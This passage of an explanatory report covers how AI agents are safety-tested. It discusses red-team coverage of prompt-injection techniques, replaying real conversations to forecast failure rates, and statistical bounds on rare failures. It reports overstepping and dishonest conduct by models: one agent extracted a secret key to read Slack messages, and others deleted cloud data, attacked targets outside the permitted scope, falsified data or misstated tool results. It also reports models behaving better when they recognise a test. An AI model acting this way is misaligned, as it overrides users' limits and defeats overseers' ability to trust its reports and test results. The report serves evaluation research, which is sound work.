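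The successes were also more concentrated than chance would explain. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any of the 108 pairs, 500 successes would have missed only about one pair, and 150 would have reached about 81. The program had even kept a count for each combination and prompted the attack-writing model to favour the neglected ones. Coverage was still rising when Li and colleagues stopped, and the benchmark they built from the results covers 100 pairs. It has 330 cases, or about three per pair, which is enough to show that a pair can cause a failure but not to estimate how often it does.

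Pairs leave out other factors too. Li and colleagues also vary the stage and which of five kinds of file the attack uses, which makes 1,080 combinations, so 500 successes could not cover them all. The stage matters a great deal for some strategies. In OpenClaw, one that relies on the agent's memory succeeded 19% of the time at the injection stage and 67% at the trigger stage. Success rates also vary by risk. In NemoClaw, a harness designed for security, 49% of injection attacks succeeded overall, but 83% of those aimed at destructive actions did. NemoClaw would have looked considerably safer to a red team that skipped that risk.

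### Distance between texts

Testers can measure how varied attacks are without a taxonomy by comparing their texts. A program turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the testers average the distances between all pairs. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of measure for a small model trained to write attacks. On goals absent from the training data, the model's success rate rose from 20.87% before training to 29.35% after, while its successful attacks became slightly less varied.

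Success and variety did not always conflict, since the trained models that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues tried rewarding variety directly. This sometimes improved both success and variety, but it made training unstable and ruined some runs.

The textual distance between two prompts is a poor guide to whether they expose different failures. "Refund my order" and "Refund her order" differ by one word, but only the second tests whether the agent will refund a stranger's order. An attacker can also increase the distance without finding a new failure. Damianakis and Psounis note that attackers trained to be diverse have done this by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant words.

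The result also depends on which program measures the distance. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's successes were about as varied as those of AutoPI's sweep when measured with one program and more varied when measured with another, even though PIMiner's covered nine fewer techniques. On the scenarios that the benchmark's standard attack didn't break, the sweep's successes were more varied with both programs.

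### What an empty cell means

When a red team has no success in a category, the system may be resistant to that kind of attack, or the team may have searched badly. AutoPI's sweep had no success with three of the taxonomy's 34 techniques, but each of the three worked for at least one other attacker. Every technique therefore worked against Qwen3.6-35B, and the sweep's failure with those three was not evidence of safety. The sweep moved on as soon as it broke a scenario, so techniques late in its order had fewer chances.

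Li and colleagues wrote the attacks with DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested them on an agent running the same model, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. A pair could be empty because DeepSeek resists those attacks or because it writes them poorly. Either way, an empty pair does not show that another company's model is safe.

A benchmark's old attacks can have a success rate near zero even when a model has serious weaknesses that those attacks don't reach. On AgentDojo and a related benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time. In Li and colleagues' injection tests, the same models in OpenClaw failed 65% and 62% of the time, respectively. The attacks differ in kind, so the gap doesn't measure how much the older benchmarks understate any one risk.

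A category can also have no successful attacks because the test is faulty. In work by Padmakumar and colleagues, there were some goals that neither the trained nor the untrained attacker ever achieved. The step that turned each goal into instructions for the attacker had altered the details, so the attacker was pursuing something different from what the scorer checked for.

Finding no successful attacks in a category is better evidence of resistance when the red team has made many serious attempts. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's sweep broke only six of 97 scenarios, and 25 of the 34 techniques never worked. The sweep could try each sub-technique up to four times in each of the 91 scenarios it failed to break, or up to 364 times in total. That is reasonable evidence that Haiku resists these techniques when they are carried out by Qwen3.6-35B, the model that wrote the attacks. A more capable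 attacker might do better with the same techniques.

### When a search stops finding anything new

Red teams can plot the number of distinct kinds of failure they have found against the number of attempts. The curve usually rises quickly and then flattens. The flattening is evidence that few kinds of failure remain only if the search could have found them and later attackers will search in much the same way.

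The AutoPI experiments tested the first assumption. When the program only reworked one known attack, it had used 20 successful techniques by the 100th attempt per scenario and added none in the next 429. A team with these results would have had good reason to stop, but at least 14 other techniques worked against the same model. The sweep had reached 24 techniques by the 100th attempt and 31 by the 529th.

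A curve can therefore flatten because the search method has exhausted the techniques it can produce. Random samples of 98 successes contained an average of 20.4 techniques for PIMiner and 22.9 for AutoPI's sweep, but the full sets of successes contained 22 and 31. Based on the samples alone, the two attackers would have seemed to have similar coverage.

An attacker that is free to use any technique may not fully explore any one of them. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind results in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model held out in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't concentrate on it enough.

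### Estimating the kinds nobody has found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (2018) applied their methods to software testing, with kinds of program behaviour in place of species. A red team can use the same methods if it sorts its findings into kinds. Suppose a team has 200 findings (n) of 40 kinds, of which 12 kinds appeared once (f₁) and six appeared twice (f₂).

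chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

unseen kinds ≥ about f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 144 ÷ 12 = 12

The first formula is the Good–Turing estimate. It works because a finding chosen at random from the 200 would be new to someone who had seen the other 199 only if none of those were of the same kind. That is true for 12 of the 200, which gives a probability of 6%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats this probability as a measure of the risk that remains after testing.

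The second formula comes from the statistician Anne Chao. Suppose each rare kind turns up once on average in 200 findings. By chance, about as many kinds would then turn up zero times as once, and half as many would turn up twice. The team's results fit this pattern, with 12 kinds appearing once and six twice, so about 12 are probably missing. If some rare kinds are harder to find than others, the number missing is likely to be higher, which makes the estimate a lower bound. (Readers may meet the formula in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which prints it as the total number of kinds, but the 40 kinds already seen have to be added to get a total of 52.)

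The team can expect about 17 more findings before it sees a new kind. Each finding is a successful attack, so if one attempt in 20 succeeds, this would take about 330 attempts. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on 18 rare kinds. A standard 95% confidence interval for the number of unseen kinds would run from about three to 45.

The answer also depends on which findings the team counts as the same kind. Suppose it ran no more tests but decided that six of the 12 kinds it had found once were really three kinds found twice each. It would then have 37 kinds, six found once and nine found twice. The estimated chance of finding a new kind would fall to 3%, and the estimated number of unseen kinds would fall to two.

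*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares two rules for deciding whether a failure is new. It calculates an upper bound on the probability of an unseen failure, and the bound stays valid however long the testers continue. Under one rule, GPT-5.6 Sol groups failures by how a developer would mitigate them. Under the other, a failure is new if its description is not similar enough to that of any earlier failure. The bound held under both rules, but the probability it limits means something different under each.

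### An attacker who chooses where to look

Both formulas assume that every finding is an independent draw by the same method from a system that doesn't change. That assumption is fairly natural for a program that feeds random inputs to software, but red teams routinely violate it because a success gives them ideas for the next attempt.

Suppose an automated red team follows every discovery with four variants of it. After 40 discoveries, all of different kinds, it has 200 findings, five of each kind. Since no kind appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next finding is of a new kind would be 0%. Yet all 40 independent discoveries were of new kinds, which suggests that many more kinds haven't been found.

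Steering can also make the estimate too high. The program in *AutoRedClaw* avoids combinations it has already found, which should increase the number of kinds that appear only once and so raise the estimate. A developer who fixes each problem as the team reports it has the same effect, because no kind can then appear twice.

Even if the team samples perfectly, its 6% describes only its own search. *Articulation Upper Bounds* likewise limits its estimates to what its sampling process has not yet drawn. An attacker who discovers one of the 12 missing kinds can use it every time, instead of drawing at random from the team's distribution, and can tell others about it. A kind that makes up one in 1,000 of the red team's findings could therefore make up most of the real attacks. The 6% also isn't a failure rate for ordinary customers.

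A high estimate is still useful as a warning. If 12 of the 40 kinds appeared only once, the team has good reason to continue, whatever an attacker might do. A low estimate is much weaker as reassurance, but it becomes stronger if a second team using different methods also finds nothing new.

### Breadth and later robustness

Developers train new models on the attacks that red teams find, so broad coverage might make those models harder to break. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks and can't say whether covering 31 techniques instead of 21 would help. They do cite several relevant results from others:

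- In one experiment, researchers added machine-written attacks to a model's training, but the attacks clustered on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.
- A study of jailbreaks kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the range of attack skills in it. Models trained on a wider range resisted unfamiliar attacks better.
- Anthropic trained a model to recognise injected instructions in the results of its tools. Early versions then became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted in.

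The jailbreak study is the most informative of these because it separates breadth from quantity. The five-point rise in the two-template experiment is small, and the experiment can't show whether a broader set of attacks would have avoided it.

Some evidence also supports narrow training. SecAlign, a defence trained on two simple types of attack, reportedly resisted stronger types that were not in its training data. Attackers later broke its successor by adapting their attacks to it. On balance, breadth probably helps, but none of these results shows which way of counting breadth best predicts the benefit.

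### People and programs compared

Automated red teams are cheap to run. The program in *AutoRedClaw* cost less than $0.10 per successful attack. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses attempts at hacking challenges on a platform called Crucible. Users who used any automation succeeded at 69.5% of challenges, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The success rate was 76.9% for users who relied entirely on automation and 63.1% for those who combined it with manual work.

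Users chose their own methods, so these figures don't show that automation caused the difference. Only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled. People may also have switched to manual work for challenges that their programs couldn't solve, which would make the combined approach look worse than it is. The figures measure success, so they don't show which group found more kinds of failure.

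*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two further reasons why human and automated attackers are hard to compare. Human attackers range from experts to beginners who submit the same thing repeatedly, so an average can greatly understate what the best can do. Each attempt also takes much more effort for a person than for a program, so a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts. The comparison would then be unfair to the program if it used success per attempt, and to people if it used total successes.

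*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the coverage of human experts and an automated system. With the same number of queries to the open model GPT-OSS-20B, three experts found 12 vulnerabilities in five of six categories, while the automated system found 47 in all six. When Wei and colleagues removed the requirement to cover every category, the system still found 44, but in only two categories. The comparison is weak evidence about people because it involves three experts, one model and a system that the researchers built themselves. The result for the coverage requirement is more useful because it shows that the total number of vulnerabilities found can stay almost the same when coverage falls sharply.

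Automated systems can also cover a long list of topics with little human effort. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated tests for 314 risk categories and report that these were as diverse as tests curated by people. This coverage measures what the system tried, so it can be complete even if the system finds no failures. The categories came from people, as did many of the attacks, because one part of the system searches recent research papers for new methods to adapt.

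Comparing which vulnerabilities each side found would be most informative. If ten of the experts' 12 were among the program's 47, the program could replace most of the experts' work on that model. If only two were, each side would have missed most of what the other found, and a developer would have a strong reason to pay for both.

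## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A shop that wants to switch its refund agent to a new model could use past conversations to forecast how often its customers will run into a failure. It could take last month's conversations, cut each one off just after a message from the customer, and have the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies would be the forecast failure rate. Red-team attacks can't be used to estimate this rate, because attackers choose inputs that are likely to cause a failure rather than the ordinary ones customers send.

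OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported how well it worked for models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). A random sample of real conversations reflects the mix of languages, lengths and topics in actual use, so testers don't have to list the conditions or estimate their shares for the weighted sum.

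### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample openings.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. **Replay.** The new model writes the next reply, in software that resembles the real product.
3. **Look for new faults.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
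4. **Freeze the graders and forecast.** For each behaviour, the researchers fix the instructions for a language model that decides whether a reply shows it. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check after release.** The same graders score a sample of the new model's real replies.

The fifth step is unusual for a safety test, because it can show that the developer's forecast was wrong.

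Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They used GPT-5 as the grader.

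### Which way the rates moved

OpenAI already had a conventional test for nine of the kinds of disallowed content, made up of real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Across three changes of model, this gives 27 cases in which both the replay and the conventional test predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The replay got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the conventional test got it right in seven.

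The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported this result, as 92% against 54%. The result is encouraging but rests on only 13 cases. The replay was right and the hard prompts wrong in just five of them. Three of those five concerned extremist content, where the hard prompts produced no failures from any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the other nine come from older releases, whose real failure rates were already known. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times.

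### How close the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. If the real rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5 and worst errors roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

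| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the rate for tool results to within 5%, even though that rate more than tripled from one model to the next. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

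A forecaster who knew nothing about GPT-5.4 could have assumed that every rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the replay would beat this simple rule. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample, and K is the number of those replies that showed the behaviour. A lower score is better. The replay scored better than the simple rule of assuming no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that randomly swapping the two methods' scores within each behaviour would make the replay look at least this good about two times in three. The study therefore provides no evidence that the replay is better overall than the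 simple rule.

The score gives more weight to common behaviours, and three of them largely determined the result. The forecast for untrue facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, but it worsened the replay's score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did, because untrue facts were nine times as common. The accurate forecast for tool results improved the score by nearly as much as the forecast for untrue facts worsened it. The effects of the other 17 behaviours almost cancelled out.

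A forecast of no change is hard to beat when rates change little. The replay's forecast was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. This favours the method, because large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The p-value was 0.64 for the first set and 0.20 for the second. After seeing the results, they noticed they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simple rule look worse than it was. Correcting the mistake produced the final p-value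 of 0.66.

The researchers also corrected the comparison with the hard prompts after seeing the results. The replay forecast rates better for six of the nine kinds of content (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this as confirmation because of the late correction.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users have different conversations from the old model's users, or because the replay software differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations as well as on openings from GPT-5.2's. For each behaviour,

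forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old openings ÷ rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings ÷ real rate).

The first factor measures the effect of the conversations, because the model and the replay software stay the same. The second measures the effect of the replay software, because the conversations come from the same source as the real rate.

Suppose a refund agent makes false promises in 15 of every 1,000 replies when it replays old conversations, 10 when it replays its own, and 20 in real use. The change in conversations multiplies the rate by 1.5, and the replay software multiplies it by 0.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is 0.75 times the real rate, or only 25% too low. One accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the replay is realistic.

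For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the replay software. If it had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is fairly encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software but can't control what users will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch arose because the replay generated replies through a different pipeline from the product, a problem they have since fixed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced its real rates with a median error of 1.2, but that figure covers disallowed content, which doesn't include calculator hacking.

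In the system card, OpenAI also changes its forecasting method to compare a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that any distortion that affects both equally cancels out. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%) and bad responses about mental health roughly 40% less often. It tested each difference at a threshold that one category in ten would cross by chance.

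But the card contains no check of the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had changed its replay software so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. The method's main advantage is that its forecasts can be tested against real rates, and a developer loses that advantage if it substantially changes the replay software between the forecast and the check.

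The conversations also change while a model is in use. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the product's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues drew their openings from a long period and now think the most recent weeks might have been a better choice.

### Tools that depend on the outside world

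Software mismatches are an engineering problem, but some tools are hard to replay even without them. Suppose that in June the shop replays a conversation from March. The new model looks up the order, but the database now shows that the customer has already had a refund, so we learn little from the model's reply about what it would have done in March. If the model can also pay refunds, replaying the conversation could send the customer real money. An agent that edits code may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, each depending on files and services that have since changed.

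Williams and colleagues replaced the tools with a second language model that writes what each tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulator could draw on four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical call gets an identical answer and a temporary fault happens again;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands;
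- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that allows reading but not writing.

In a test of realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to say which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

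This shows that realistic simulation is possible in favourable conditions. The researchers used only tasks for which they had the complete code, and they tuned the simulator against this kind of judge for eight rounds. The original conversation also helps less when the new model takes different steps from the old one, which is most likely when it behaves in a new way. Simulation would be easier in some ways for a shop, because a refund agent has three tools and one database, but the shop would still need a copy of the database as it stood at each moment.

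The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that before releasing Astra, its current flagship, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to put down to chance. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

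### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's stated or inferred recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, its test results no longer reliably predict its behavior in use.

Suppose the refund agent pays forbidden refunds 5% of the time when it classifies a request as real, but only 0.5% of the time when it classifies the request as a test. If it classifies 90% of test requests and 5% of real requests as tests, it will fail 0.95% of the time in the test and about 4.8% of the time in use. Matching the test to real use on language, length and tools would not correct this difference, because the failure rate depends on whether the agent classifies a request as a test.

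A related habit, metagaming, can persist in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) defines it as reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring that are not part of the scenario. A model that follows a rule only because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it doesn't think it is being tested. It may break the rule when it believes nobody keeps records, such as in a setting with strict privacy requirements.

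OpenAI trained its o3 model to avoid covert misbehaviour, which fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. OpenAI warns that this may be partly because the model got better at recognising tests. A model's written reasoning can't settle whether that happened. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at the end of one stage of training with the released version, in a test that tempts a model to falsify records. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

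Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, because their openings contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using three measures. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from real use or a test. Monitors also searched the original model's reasoning for metagaming and for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested.

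| Source | Judged to be a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The first measure shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted. The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

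The 26.80% rate for scheming also comes largely from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which made up more than half of the scheming runs and had a rate of 43.68%. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never stated that it was being tested.

Stated awareness of being tested was slightly less common in the replay than in real use. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter says that models tend to raise the possibility of a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and thinks this explains the lower rate in replays without simulated tools.

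The results for agents are less reassuring. In the Astra replay, which used simulated tools, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so the gap may partly reflect differences between models. OpenAI considers it more informative that the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's replayed runs for the real ones 42.6% of the time. But Astra may have recognized replays that the judge missed. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had stated its awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's better result, though the models may have been aware without writing it down.

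Two outside groups had the same difficulty testing Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one simulated task, compared with 36% for Sol. But in 41% to 51% of runs across Apollo's tests, depending on how long Astra reasoned, it stated that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

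Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly believes they aren't real, the exercises overstate the danger.

### When old conversations are a poor guide

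Even a perfectly realistic replay needs three premises to hold.

**Replaying old conversations assumes that future use resembles past use.** If the shop gives its agent a payment tool for the first time, its old conversations contain no customers who expected an instant refund, and none of the arguments customers will try once they learn that the agent can pay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether the method works after such changes, because all four models they studied were from the same series and in the same product.

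The sample also left out much existing use, including business accounts, OpenAI employees, Codex, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people may prefer for sensitive subjects. It also excluded the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. A refund agent would normally run through the API, so the ChatGPT forecasts don't cover it, and the shop would have to replay its own records. A small shop may not have enough records to reveal an uncommon failure.

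**The method assumes that one new reply per conversation is enough.** Some of the conversations are long, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. Suppose the new model tends to promise a refund in its third reply and then, because of that promise, pay it in its fourth. A replay of the fourth reply would miss the payment because it starts from the old model's third reply, which contains no promise. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

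**The method assumes that its graders are accurate.** Comparing the forecast with real replies after release can't confirm this, because the same graders score both. If a grader misses half of all false promises in both, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high. Graders can also count acceptable replies as failures. OpenAI traced one poor score for GPT-5.5 to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations.

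Some behaviours are visible only in a model's reasoning. For example, a grader can tell a deliberate falsehood about a tool from an honest mistake only if the reasoning shows whether the model had the correct information. The monitor in the Astra replay also relied on the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's own tests show that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be because the monitor missed more cases.

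The audit for new faults also relies on an untested assumption, that it will detect any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common and they already knew about it when they ran the audit.

### Public conversations for outside researchers

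OpenAI developed this method, tested it on its own models and used its own models to grade the results. But it registered its forecasts publicly and published a result that went against its main hypothesis, which makes the study more credible than a typical company report. Independent researchers still can't check the forecasts, because repeating the work requires OpenAI's private data.

They could run a similar replay on public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

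*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but they can't show whether a failure's rate has doubled. The replay also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, even though no model had done it when people wrote those conversations.

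Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

WildChat is a poor source for forecasts about agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For six behaviours connected with tools or longer tasks, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6, which covers eight behaviours, including all six. A few extreme values from very small counts may have inflated the ratio. The shop could learn something from WildChat about how a model talks to customers, but very little about how it handles refunds.

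Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which private data don't. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Anthropic researchers had also ranked 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement might mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. A more cautious explanation, which Sheahan and Carroll also consider, is that common faults such as poor refusals and invented facts drive both rankings.

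The paper acknowledges that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges could share that preference. A judge from another developer would be a better check, and outside researchers could run one because the conversations are public.

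## Failures too rare to appear in a test

A replay of real conversations can only count failures that occur in its sample. If a failure happens once in ten million replies, a sample of 1.3 million will most likely contain no example of it, but a product that sends ten million replies a day will produce about one such failure a day. Testers therefore need to know what a test without failures rules out, and whether its results give any warning of failures it was too small to show.

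### The rule of three

Suppose the refund agent has the same chance p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any p that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

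After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10 million requests would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

The rule applies to independent runs. If testers run each of 100 requests 30 times, they have 3,000 runs, but the repeats add little when the outcome depends mainly on the request. The bound is then closer to 3 in 100 than to 3 in 3,000.

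### A bound for every configuration

The bound of 1 in 1,000 applies to the mix of conditions in the test. To get the same bound for each of the refund agent's 864 configurations, the shop needs 3,000 clean runs in each, or about 2.6 million in total. Some configurations with a higher failure rate could still pass. If all 864 had a failure rate just over 1 in 1,000, each would have nearly a 5% chance of a clean test, so about 43 would pass. To be 95% confident that every configuration is within the bound, the shop needs about 9,800 clean runs in each, or 8.4 million in total.

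Pooling the configurations takes far fewer runs. If the shop spreads 3,000 runs evenly over the grid and sees no failures, the average failure rate across the configurations is at most about 1 in 1,000. But each configuration gets only three or four runs, and one with three clean runs could still have a failure rate of 63%. The pooled bound applies to customers only if the agent fails about equally often in every configuration or customers use the configurations in the same proportions as the test.

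Suppose the agent fails 20% of the time in one configuration and never in the others. Its average failure rate across configurations is 0.02%, well within the bound, and the pooled test has nearly a 50% chance of missing the problem. If 10% of customers' requests fall in that configuration, the agent fails on 2% of their requests, which is 20 times the bound.

Common failures take far fewer runs to find. If the agent fails 5% of the time in one configuration, 59 runs of that configuration have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Running all 864 configurations 59 times takes about 51,000 runs. Running each row of the 16-row covering array 59 times takes only 944, which is enough if the failure depends on at most two factors.

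### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that runs each request once and counts failures can't distinguish a request the agent always handles safely from one it mishandles once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour in question.

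Much of the risk often comes from the few queries that are most likely to elicit a failure. A test of 1,000 queries gives rough estimates of the elicitation probability that one query in 100 exceeds and the probability that one in 1,000 exceeds. The aim is to extrapolate from these to the probability that one in 100,000 exceeds.

For this, Jones and colleagues need a scale on which the tail forms a straight line. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the height of rare floods, shows that the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel family. The share S of queries that score above ψ then falls exponentially in the tail, so its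 logarithm falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S is 1/n at that score, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a.

(The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed.) The paper estimates a and b from the ten highest test scores. Its argument for expecting the Gumbel family is partly an analogy with how a model's error falls during training, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it predicts.

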